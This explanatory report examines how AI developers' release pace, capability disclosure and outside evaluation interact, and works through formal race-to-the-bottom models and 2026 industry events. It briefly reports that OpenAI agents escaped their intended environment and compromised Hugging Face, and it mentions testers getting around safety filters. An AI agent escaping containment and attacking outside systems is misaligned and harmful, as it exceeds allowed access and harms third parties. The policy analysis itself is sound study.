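# Trade-offs among competition, information disclosure and external scrutiny in AI development

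## What release pace, disclosure and outside scrutiny are, and how they could conflict

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, compete for customers, investors and researchers. Each decides how soon to release a new model, how much to tell others about it, and how much to let outsiders examine it. These decisions affect one another. A developer that waits for outside testers may fall behind a rival that does not, and one that publishes its test results shows rivals how much progress it has made. Researchers disagree about how large these effects are and whether they make a serious accident more or less likely.

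### The three quantities, and what counts as safety

Release pace is how quickly a developer puts new models into use, and how much rivals' actions affect its release dates. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that OpenAI had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Capability disclosure is information a developer gives others about what its models, released or unreleased, can do. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published internal measurements of how well successive OpenAI models predict the next piece of text in a fixed sample of company code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Lower scores are better. They run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which models began to consistently solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, according to Hindustan Times'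 *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Developers usually guard such figures as trade secrets. Pachocki conceded that they help competitors see where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety measures across the industry were more urgent.

External scrutiny is the examination of a developer's models or safeguards by people it does not employ. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It gave them office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

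Anthropic and OpenAI are two of the leading developers in late 2026. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined them in signing a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. No Chinese developer is among the signatories listed, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has cited Chinese competition as the reason American companies cannot pause.

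Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to Mills's sources, and an unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Internal capability (what a developer's strongest unreleased models can do) therefore has to be distinguished from public capability. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that anyone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that its rate of progress has not changed, apart from one jump, but the acceleration is plain once the internal models are included.

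"Safety" has a less precise meaning than any of these terms. In a formal model it usually means a probability of disaster, which falls as developers put in more effort. In studies of what companies do, it tends to mean the safeguards they have in place, such as testing, monitoring and security. It can also be measured by incidents. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development as a result, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Incidents are the most concrete of these measures, but they are hard to use here because the count depends on disclosure. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Axios that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. A developer that adopted such a policy could look more dangerous the next year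 only because it reported more of its incidents.

### Who learns what, and when

Disclosure needs dividing further, because the arguments about it often concern different things.

A developer can disclose what a model can do, how it made the model, or what evidence it has that the model is safe. A rival can learn from a benchmark score that some level of performance is possible, and from a training method how to reach it. Evidence of safety may give a rival little to copy, although a detailed account of a monitoring system could help someone evade it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) discuss these differences for models that developers use internally in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* Even among facts about capability, they find some more sensitive than others. They argue that competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own AI research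 if a developer announced that it had moved much of its computing power to internal use.

Who receives the information matters as much, because a developer cannot inform the public without also informing its rivals. Governments and evaluators can receive information in confidence, and Charnock and colleagues would share the sensitive details with them and publish summaries. The two versions can differ a good deal. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of a risk report it had published in August. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

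Developers don't always disclose information about a model when they release it. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. Information can also come out early by accident. In March 2026, a misconfigured publishing system at Anthropic exposed draft announcements of its Claude Mythos model, which the company was still testing with selected customers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).

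Much of the dispute over whether transparency intensifies a race depends on what developers disclose, to whom and when. Publishing training methods to everyone before release could intensify a race even if showing safety evidence to a regulator does not. Applying a result about one combination to another requires further argument.

### How each pair could conflict or fit together

Pace and disclosure could conflict because a developer in a hurry has less time to write up its tests. The late results for Gemini 2.5 Pro are consistent with this, but they don't establish that haste was the cause. Releasing a model also discloses information, because anyone can test it once it is on sale, while outsiders learn about a model kept inside the company mainly from what its developer chooses to tell them. There is sharper disagreement about how disclosure affects pace. Charnock and colleagues worry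 that some announcements would make rivals accelerate, while Pachocki hopes that a common measure of progress will let developers agree on a limit.

The obvious conflict between release pace and outside scrutiny is delay. METR's review of Anthropic's internal data took about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. Over roughly the same months, Anthropic finished training two more models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If a model's release had to wait for a review that long, its successor might well finish training first. But outside testers also find faults that would cost more to fix later. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found ways around the filters, and the companies used the findings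 to strengthen them. Scrutiny may also help companies commercially. Airlines profit from governments overseeing safety and investigating every incident, as OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) notes. AI companies now similarly present outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing down.

The clearest recent conflict is between disclosure and scrutiny, even though the two seem to support each other. The deeper an evaluator's access, the more of what it sees is secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In a post that appears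 in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and called the decision a "tradeoff".

Anthropic's general position is that giving evaluators deep access can replace some publication. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), it withholds information that would help malicious actors or competitors, and evaluators who have seen that information report reasoned conclusions instead. Scrutiny can also add to disclosure. The public learned that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration only because METR had read the private version and was free to describe the difference.

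A trade-off can be real without yet constraining anyone. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the AI industry is not at the Pareto frontier, where gaining more of one value means giving up some of another. Developers inside the frontier could become more transparent without sacrificing innovation or security. The argument is plausible for measures that take little effort, such as publishing a system card on the day of release. It is weaker for METR's redacted evidence, because the company had examined the specific facts and judged that publication would do harm.

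### The race to the bottom

Most conflicts involving pace rest on a safety-speed trade-off, the assumption that time, money or computing power spent on safety slows a developer down. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, was an early account of what this trade-off implies for AI companies. All three worked at OpenAI at the time.

The argument assumes that companies would rather come first than second, and second than third. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its expected rank rises and its rivals' fall, which gives them a reason to cut their own safety work. If they all do so, they end up in about the same order as before, but with riskier systems. This is a race to the bottom, and in the worst case it continues until winning is worth almost nothing to the winner.

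The table below shows why neither of two firms can stop alone. Askell and colleagues use letters for the payoffs, but the numbers here are illustrative. The first number in each cell is Firm A's payoff and the second is Firm B's.

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm A is hasty** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Firm B is careful, Firm A gets 3 from care and 4 from haste, so it prefers haste. If Firm B is hasty, Firm A gets 0 from care and 1 from haste, so it still prefers haste. The same reasoning applies to Firm B, so both firms are hasty and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 each would get if both were careful. This outcome is the only equilibrium in this table, meaning the only set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone.

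What would change it? Let *p* be the probability that Firm A gives to Firm B being careful. Write *a* for Firm A's payoff when both are careful, *b* when it alone is careful, *c* when it alone is hasty, and *d* when both are hasty. Care is the better choice for Firm A if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

With the numbers in the table, the left side is 3*p* and the right side is 3*p* + 1, so haste is better for Firm A whatever it believes. If the payoff for being the only hasty firm falls from 4 to 2 for both firms, the condition becomes 3*p* > *p* + 1, and care is better whenever *p* is above one half. This second game has two equilibria, one with both firms careful and one with both hasty, and information that convinces each firm that the other will be careful can move them from haste to care. A change in a single payoff could therefore determine whether the same disclosure has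 any effect.

Askell and colleagues asked why drug makers, who also gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom in this way. Their most plausible explanation was that drug makers face more of the consequences of their own safety failures, through regulation, self-regulation, liability and the reactions of customers. In the table, a penalty of 2 for every hasty firm has this effect by making care the better choice for any value of *p*. They expected these forces to be weaker for AI, because customers and regulators cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. Disclosure and scrutiny might help customers and regulators judge safety, even if trust between the firms stays low.

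The paper acknowledged that its argument relied on several assumptions. It required at least a moderate advantage to being first, though the paper cited research in which late entrants often do better. It also treated care as all or nothing, when companies can invest any amount in it, and assumed that each company understands perfectly what the other is doing. Finally, it modelled the firms as playing a single game. The paper described this as erring towards pessimism, because companies that meet repeatedly can reward and punish one another. The trade-off itself is also open to doubt, because safety work might make a product more reliable and bring in customers sooner, which would reduce or remove the advantage of rushing.

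### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Formal models show what follows from a set of assumptions. Changing one payoff above was enough to make trust matter, but the model can't establish which payoffs describe AI companies in 2026. Experiments and simulation games put people in such situations and can vary one condition at a time. They show how participants respond to incentives a researcher has set, but participants know they are playing a game and have far less at stake than a company does.

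The record of what developers have done, including release dates, published tests and terms of access, is direct evidence about the relevant companies. It cannot show what a developer would have done without rivals, and it is least complete where it matters most. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and use their most advanced models, especially those that stay inside the company. The record also contains no catastrophe, so it offers only indirect evidence of how likely one is, through safeguards and smaller incidents.

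Field studies from other industries come closer to showing cause and effect, because researchers can compare many firms before and after a rule changed. Their results are hard to apply to AI, because inspectors know what a safe restaurant or factory looks like, but nobody can yet say with confidence what a safe frontier model looks like. Laws and agreements establish what developers must do or have promised to do, but not whether they comply or whether anyone is safer as a result. Most AI rules are too new to have produced much evidence on either question.

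## Models of what rivals know about each other's capabilities

In the two-firm game above, each firm's choice could depend on whether it expected its rival to be careful. Developers are also unsure how capable their rivals are, which affects how much safety they will give up to win. In much of an influential early model, teams that knew more took greater risks, although one might expect secrecy to be more dangerous because a developer that cannot see its rivals may imagine them closer than they are. Later models show that the early model's result depends on how much a small lead is worth and what the teams can do besides race.

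### A race in which the highest score wins

An early model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that *AI & Society* published in 2016. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

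µ measures how much capability matters relative to skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, that extra point will seldom make up for a difference in capability, but if µ is 0.1, any team can overtake any other by dropping enough precautions.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is called enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Between companies, enmity is more naturally read as what a developer loses by coming second, which need not involve any ill will.

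Armstrong and colleagues worked out the equilibrium for three states of knowledge. With no information, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With private information, each team knows only its own. With public information, every team knows everyone's.

### How much safety each team chooses

With no information, all the teams face the same problem and choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *es* and the expected gain is ε*es*/µ. The cost arises in the cases where the team would have won anyway, because its AI is now more likely to fail. Those cases have probability 1/*n*, so the cost is ε/*n*. Teams have no reason to change their safety level when the gain equals the cost, which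 happens at

*s* = µ/(*en*),

or at *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

With private information, a team can adjust its safety to its own capability. A weak team wins only if every other team is weaker still. Lower safety costs it something only when it wins, which is rarely, so it has little to lose by gambling. A strong team expects to win and has more reason to protect what it will probably get. Setting gain equal to cost again gives

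*s*(*c*) = *c*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1),

with the same ceiling of 1. Stronger teams still finish with higher scores, so the most capable team always wins. The dangerous races are therefore the ones in which even the best team is weak.

With public information, the only thing that matters is the leader's margin over the second team, written Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team to overtake. If the leader's safety is *s*, the second team can win only by going below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Conceding is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It concedes as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, and the highest safety level for which this holds is

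*s* = Δ/*e*,

or 1 if the margin is larger than *e*.

Suppose that the leader is 0.3 ahead and *e* is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake, the second team would have to drop to 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.3. Conceding also gives it 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking. The leader would choose 0.6 whether the two capabilities were 0.4 and 0.1 or 1.9 and 1.6, because its choice depends on the gap between them. A very capable team with a close rival therefore takes larger risks than a mediocre team with a distant one.

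If two equally capable teams choose the same *s* and a coin toss decides the winner, each expects *s*(1 − *e*/2). A team that chooses a slightly lower level wins for certain and expects almost *s*, a gain of about *es*/2. Its rival can reason in the same way, so both keep cutting until safety reaches zero. Two teams that know they are equal therefore cause a disaster for certain, even if *e* is only 0.01 and they hardly care which of them wins. This happens because an infinitesimal cut in safety turns an even chance into a sure victory. Real technology projects are unlikely to work this way, since nobody knows exactly how much effort will be enough to come first.

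### Two races worked through

The table gives the probability of disaster in two races between two teams, calculated from the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' report.

| Race | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, capability matters (*e* = 1, µ = 2) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Lower enmity, corner-cutting matters (*e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

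In the high-enmity race, risk rises as the teams know more about capabilities. The no-information formula gives a safety level of 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so there is no risk. With private information, a team's safety is half its capability. The higher of two random capabilities between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. With public information, the leader's safety equals its capability lead over its rival, up to a maximum of 1. Averaging over all possible leads gives a risk of 5/12, or about 0.42.

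In the lower-enmity race, the no-information formula gives a safety level of 0.5. With private information, safety is capability divided by 1.5. The winner's capability averages 1/3, so its safety averages 0.22 and the risk is 0.78. With public information, the average margin is 1/6, and dividing by 0.5 gives an average safety of 1/3 and a risk of 0.67. The risk in this race is therefore lower when the teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

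Enmity helps to explain the reversal. Under public information, halving enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety that a leader can maintain at a given margin. Under private information, it changes the divisor from 2 to 1.5, which raises a team's safety by only a third. Teams that mind losing less therefore benefit more from knowing how their capabilities compare with their rivals'.

A larger µ, by contrast, makes public information more dangerous relative to private information. Under private information, a race is dangerous when both teams are weak, and the probability of that falls with the square of µ. Under public information, a race is dangerous when the teams are close in capability, and the probability of that falls only in proportion to µ. If *e* stays at 0.5, public information becomes more dangerous than private information once µ passes about 1.7.

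The report's abstract states that danger increases with what teams know about each other and about themselves. This overstates the model's result, since public information can be safer than private when enmity and µ are both low, as the body of the report states. No information is always the safest state in the model, but it is hard to see how anyone could act on that. Armstrong and colleagues defended the no-information case by observing that the AI researchers of their day knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. By contrast, a developer in late 2026 has detailed internal measurements of its own models, as the figures that OpenAI published in November show. Disclosure policy can only affect what developers know about one another, so the relevant comparison is between private and public information, and which of these is safer depends on enmity and µ.

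In all three states of knowledge, risk falls as µ increases and rises with enmity. More competitors also usually mean more risk, but under private information they can reduce it. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0.56 to 0.72. At µ = 5, it lowers the risk from 0.03 to 0.013, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

### When a small lead does not guarantee victory

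Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this set-up but removed the certainty that the highest score wins. Their players are two states developing a dangerous military technology. If one state's score is ahead by *d*, it wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*md*)).

The number *m* measures the race's decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At *m* = 0, each side is equally likely to win whatever anyone does. A lead of 0.1 wins 60% of the time at *m* = 4, 67% at *m* = 7 and more than 99% at *m* = 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues' race.

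This removes the jump in the payoffs. When two states know they are level, a state that cuts safety by a tiny ε now raises its chance of winning by only ε*m*/4. Winning instead of losing is still worth *es*, and the expected loss from the cut is still ε/2, because each state would have won half the time anyway. The expected gain equals the expected loss at *s* = 2/(*em*). With *e* = 0.9, level states choose full safety if *m* is below about 2.2, a safety level of 0.56 at *m* = 4, and 0.32 at *m* = 7. With *e* = 0.01, they would cut safety only if *m* were above 200, so the certain disaster between near-indifferent equals resulted from assuming infinite decisiveness.

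In this model, learning a rival's position can lower or raise risk. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the one behind sees little point in taking risks and the one ahead has little to fear. If they discover they are close, they cut safety to gain an edge. Which effect is larger depends on *m*.

The table shows the probability of disaster at µ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, the values Emery-Xu and colleagues used for their main comparison. The private and public figures for *m* = 4 and *m* = 7 come from expected safety levels in an earlier version of the work, Emery, Park and Trager (2022), *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The other figures follow from the formulas in the published paper and in *Racing to the Precipice*.

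| Decisiveness | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 4 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| *m* = 7 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Public information is safer than private information when decisiveness (*m*) is 4 and more dangerous when it is 7, with the two about equally risky near 6. Lowering decisiveness from 7 to 4 reduces the risk under public information by 16 percentage points, about twice the reduction under private information. Under public information, most of the danger comes from states that know the race is close, and they quickly become more careful when cutting corners gives them less advantage. Under private information, a weak state never learns that it has no realistic chance of winning, so it keeps taking risks even when they are less likely to succeed.

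Emery-Xu and colleagues concluded that public information is the more dangerous state only when decisiveness is high. Judging by the table, the extra danger can be very small even then. It is about 2.5 percentage points at *m* = 7 and disappears when *m* has no limit. For these values of µ and *e*, decisiveness matters much more than whether the rivals can see each other's capabilities. Openness adds more danger in some other races, such as the one with *e* = 1 and µ = 2 above, where it raised the danger from 0.33 to 0.42 under unlimited decisiveness.

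As empirical support for their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues pointed out in a plain-language summary that leading AI labs regularly published their capabilities and still invested heavily in safety, which Armstrong and colleagues' model would not predict. Emery-Xu and colleagues attributed this to uncertainty about how the technology would develop. That is possible, but low enmity or a large µ would have the same effect.

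The published paper also offers four historical cases, one for each combination of public or private information and a small or large gap. The clearest is the race to build intercontinental missiles. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a case of a state gambling because it believed it was behind, and suggest that credible information might have prevented the race. They contrast it with the launch of the Sputnik satellite, also in October 1957, which publicly demonstrated that the rivals were close. The United States then hurried its own satellite into orbit within four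 months.

These cases illustrate the mechanism but hardly test it, because the paper chose them to fit the four combinations and they mostly show spending and speed rather than neglected safety. The missile case also involved deliberate exaggeration, whereas states in the model never deceive one another. If anything, that case supports verifying claims about capability, since an unverified boast can do as much harm as a true one.

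### When the loser can also cause a disaster

Armstrong and colleagues' race model also assumes that only the winner's safety matters, which is hard to defend for AI. A developer that is behind can still test and deploy dangerous systems. OpenAI agents compromised Hugging Face in 2026, before any developer had won the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore added a safety-sharing parameter, γ. The chance of avoiding disaster becomes γ times the winner's safety level plus (1 − γ) times the loser's. Only the winner's level counts when γ = 1, as before, and both count equally when γ = 0.5.

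On balance, this weakens each state's incentive to invest in safety. A state that does so still bears the full loss in performance, but its precautions now provide only part of the protection it enjoys if it wins. The rest depends on its rival. Each state is therefore tempted to leave the work to the other, as countries do with carbon emissions. The 2022 version calls this moral hazard, and the published paper calls it a public-good effect. There is also a weaker effect in the other direction. Because even a losing state's precautions now do some good, some weak states in the model become more careful, provided that enmity is below 1.

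Under no information, moving from γ = 1 to a lower value multiplies the equilibrium safety level by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − *e*), as long as safety was not already at its ceiling. With *e* = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.55. In the race with *m* = 7 in the table, safety would fall from 0.93 to 0.51, so the risk of disaster would rise from 0.07 to 0.49. This change is much larger than any in the table from switching between private and public information. In the paper's simulations, sharing the burden of safety more equally also raised the risk under private and public information.

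In their summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues tentatively concluded that if losers can cause disasters, policymakers should pay more attention to the most capable developers and give them reasons not to shirk on safety, for example by sharing safety knowledge with them. In the model, weaker states become more cautious in that case, and the fairly capable ones, which are likelier to win, become the riskiest. The recommendation is slightly surprising, because the obvious worry about a loser that can cause a disaster is that it will be reckless.

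### Laggards that gamble and leaders that share

Each competitor in these models chooses a safety level once, and then the race ends. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that can delay deployment. Their knowledge of a technology grows by chance over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. If a state reaches the highest level of knowledge before the game ends, it can deploy safely and win.

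This is a model of public information, because each state can see the other's level of knowledge. Even so, a close race is sometimes safer than an uneven one. A laggard that badly wants to avoid losing, and whose existing technology has a decent chance of working, will deploy it before understanding its risks. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and it has a fair chance of reaching the safe technology first, so it becomes more cautious and the shared risk falls. If enmity is only moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to win with, the laggard waits while it is behind, and the danger comes when it catches up. This pattern does not appear in models without waiting, because a state in them can't improve its position by being patient.

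Stafford and colleagues also found that safer technology can lead to more disasters. In one example with enmity of 0.3, both states always deployed their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster was below about 17%. Just above that level, the state that was behind could hold back. A safety improvement that cut the chance from 18% to 16% would therefore tempt that state to deploy, raising the overall risk, while a much larger improvement would lower it. Safety research often looks harmless to share, but in this model sharing it could raise or lower the risk, depending on the size of the advance.

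A leader can also offer disclosure in exchange for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons gave up seeking them in exchange for civilian nuclear technology. In the AI version, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, they stop cooperating for good.

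When the everyday benefits of AI are moderately high and the stakes of reaching a transformative breakthrough are large, this bargain works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning, while a leader that is three or more discoveries ahead won't share because it has little to fear. Both prefer the deal only at a gap of two. If the penalty for losing the race falls from 4 to 1, the deal fails at every gap because the leader no longer worries enough about being overtaken.

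It might seem simpler for the leader to pay the laggard in money. But the gap would then widen while the laggard stood still, until the leader had no reason to go on paying. A laggard that foresees this may refuse from the start. Shared knowledge keeps it close enough to resume racing if the leader stops. The deal can even survive for some values of the model's parameters when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. (Whether rivals could detect a broken promise to stop is a separate problem, taken up in the next section.)

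The bargain is consistent with the worry that publishing training methods would intensify a race, because the leader in Stafford and Trager's model trades older methods to one rival rather than releasing its newest methods to everyone. The laggard also has to accept that the leader will reach the breakthrough first, which is a large concession.

### What one would need to know about the real race

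The most important unknown for choosing between these models is decisiveness, or how often a company that is slightly ahead ends up winning. Emery and colleagues suggested that it depends on the route to advanced AI. If developers only need to apply more computing power to known methods, a small lead may matter a great deal, especially if transformative abilities appear suddenly at some scale. If they need new algorithms that nobody has yet identified, luck plays a larger part. The improvement in OpenAI's internal prediction scores over successive models looks more like the first situation, but these scores measure one company's progress rather than decisiveness.

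A better indication would be how often the lead changes hands among developers whose resources stay roughly the same. Frequent changes would suggest that chance matters a lot and *m* is low. Even this evidence could mislead, because decisiveness may rise during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe such a rise in the development of the atomic bomb. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing key results. By 1942, American officials could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take. In AI, models that help develop their successors could also raise decisiveness by turning a small lead into a large one.

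The effect of disclosure also depends on whether there is anything to win. Several developers sell competing models at the same time, and one that comes second today keeps its customers and can try again, which suggests that enmity is low in the ordinary market. Enmity would be much higher if a developer expected the first company to reach some level of capability to dominate the rest permanently. The same disclosure could therefore affect two companies differently if only one of them expects this.

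The gap between the leading developers is easier to measure in principle, but outsiders see mainly the released models, which complicates decisions about disclosure. The risks in the tables are averages over all possible gaps, so they are no longer the right guide once someone knows the actual gap. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, it is usually better for rivals to learn that they are far apart than that they are nearly level.

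An evaluator with confidential access to several companies' internal models could estimate the capability gap before anyone published it. But if it announced only wide gaps, developers would soon learn to take silence as a sign that the race was close. It would therefore have to choose a publication rule before it knew the size of the gap, and the averages are the right guide for that choice. None of these models covers this problem, because what rivals know is set by assumption and developers cannot choose what to reveal. In practice, a leader might advertise its lead to discourage the others, and a laggard might hide how far behind it is.

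## Models in which rivals watch each other and can slow down

In most of the models above, each competitor chooses its level of care once, before it sees what the others do. A real developer can slow down in March, check in June whether its rivals have followed, and speed up again if they haven't. This makes slowing down less risky, but only if the rivals find out about it. Otherwise the firm falls behind, and the danger continues because its rivals are still developing.

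A race over time therefore depends on two things that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model does not include. One is the detection lag, which is how long it takes rivals to learn that a developer has changed its behaviour. The other is trust, which is how likely each developer thinks a rival would be to show restraint in return for its own.

### A race that each firm can leave only once

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose technology advances at the same steady speed until they stop developing it. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster can happen that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the disaster happens given that it hasn't yet, depends only on the technology level of the more advanced firm. Once both firms have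 stopped, the risk ends and each keeps earning profits from the technology it has built.

This model assumes that a firm that stops development can never resume, which seems odd for a software company. The August 2026 revision of Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* defends the assumption on the grounds that the firm would have to rebuild its teams and infrastructure, which might cost too much to be worthwhile.

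Suppose two firms are level and each sees at once when the other stops. If one stops, the other can go a little further, which raises its future profits by some percentage but risks losing all of them. Early in the race, the gain outweighs the risk. The two balance at some level of technology, the ceiling, and from there on a firm will stop if its rival has stopped. A firm at the ceiling therefore knows that if it stops, its rival will too. It can't do better by carrying on, because that wouldn't be worthwhile even if its rival stood still, so no equilibrium takes the technology past the ceiling.

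Even when neither firm can hide anything, the risk of disaster before they stop at the ceiling can be high. In one of the paper's examples, each firm earns a prize that grows with its own technology, multiplied by a market share that grows with its lead. With one set of the paper's illustrative numbers, the ceiling is 3.5 units of technology, and in one equilibrium both firms go all the way to it, with a 78% chance of disaster before they stop. If the firms split the market evenly whatever their technology, the ceiling would be 1.0 and the chance of disaster would be 22%, so competition for market share accounts for most of the risk in this example.

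### When news of a stop arrives late

During a detection lag, the firm that stops first loses profits to its rival's progress and still faces the hazard, because the rival is still developing. If the lag is long enough, stopping first is worse than racing. If each firm then expects the other to keep racing, both race forever and a disaster is certain. This is the worst equilibrium, but there are also equilibria in which the firms stop.

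Fudenberg and Koh's exponential example shows how long the lag has to be. A firm's profit is exp(α × own technology − β × rival's technology), and the hazard is constant. The symbols and their illustrative values are:

- α = 0.5, the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own technology
- β = 0.25, the rate at which they shrink as its rival's technology advances
- λ = 1, the hazard rate while anyone is still developing
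- r = 0.1, the rate at which firms discount future profits

Because λ is larger than α, each firm would like to stop immediately if the other did too. Racing forever is worth 1.18 times a firm's current profit, or 1/(r + λ − α + β). Stopping alone, with a rival that never finds out, is worth 0.74 times current profit, or 1/(r + λ + β). If both firms have stopped, each firm's position is worth 10 times its current profit, or 1/r.

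Let ω be the detection rate, so that a rival learns of a stop after 1/ω units of time on average. A firm that stops first then expects 0.74 plus a fraction of the difference between 0.74 and 10. The fraction is ω/(ω + r + λ + β), which rises as news travels faster. Stopping first is as good as racing when the total reaches 1.18, which happens at

ω = *r*α/(λ − α + β) = (0.1 × 0.5)/(1 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 1/15.

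The longest average lag at which a firm gains by stopping first is therefore 15 time units. With a hazard of 1, a disaster arrives after one time unit on average, so the rival has only a 1 in 16 chance of hearing about the stop before the disaster. The firm still gains by stopping first because safety is worth 10 and the race is worth little more than 1. At hazards just above 0.5, the tolerable lag falls towards five units, which is still more than twice the average time to a disaster. If two firms are sure of each other's rationality, even very poor monitoring can be enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

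When detection is faster than this threshold, every equilibrium in the exponential example ends with both firms stopping, though not necessarily at once. Each would rather stop second, because the later firm gains a little extra technology before it learns that its rival has stopped. The result is a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out hoping the other will stop first. The gain from holding out shrinks as the detection lag gets shorter. If detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot past the ceiling is at most of the same order as the lag.

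### Why faster checking can undermine trust

The calculation changes if a firm suspects that its rival would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy" and measure trust by the odds that the rival is rational. Odds of 0.09 mean about an 8% probability that it is.

Two rational firms can stop together on a date both expect, or one can stop first and hope the other follows once it finds out. Faster detection helps the firm that stops first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also makes stopping together harder to sustain, because a firm can let the date pass, check whether its rival has stopped, and only then stop itself.

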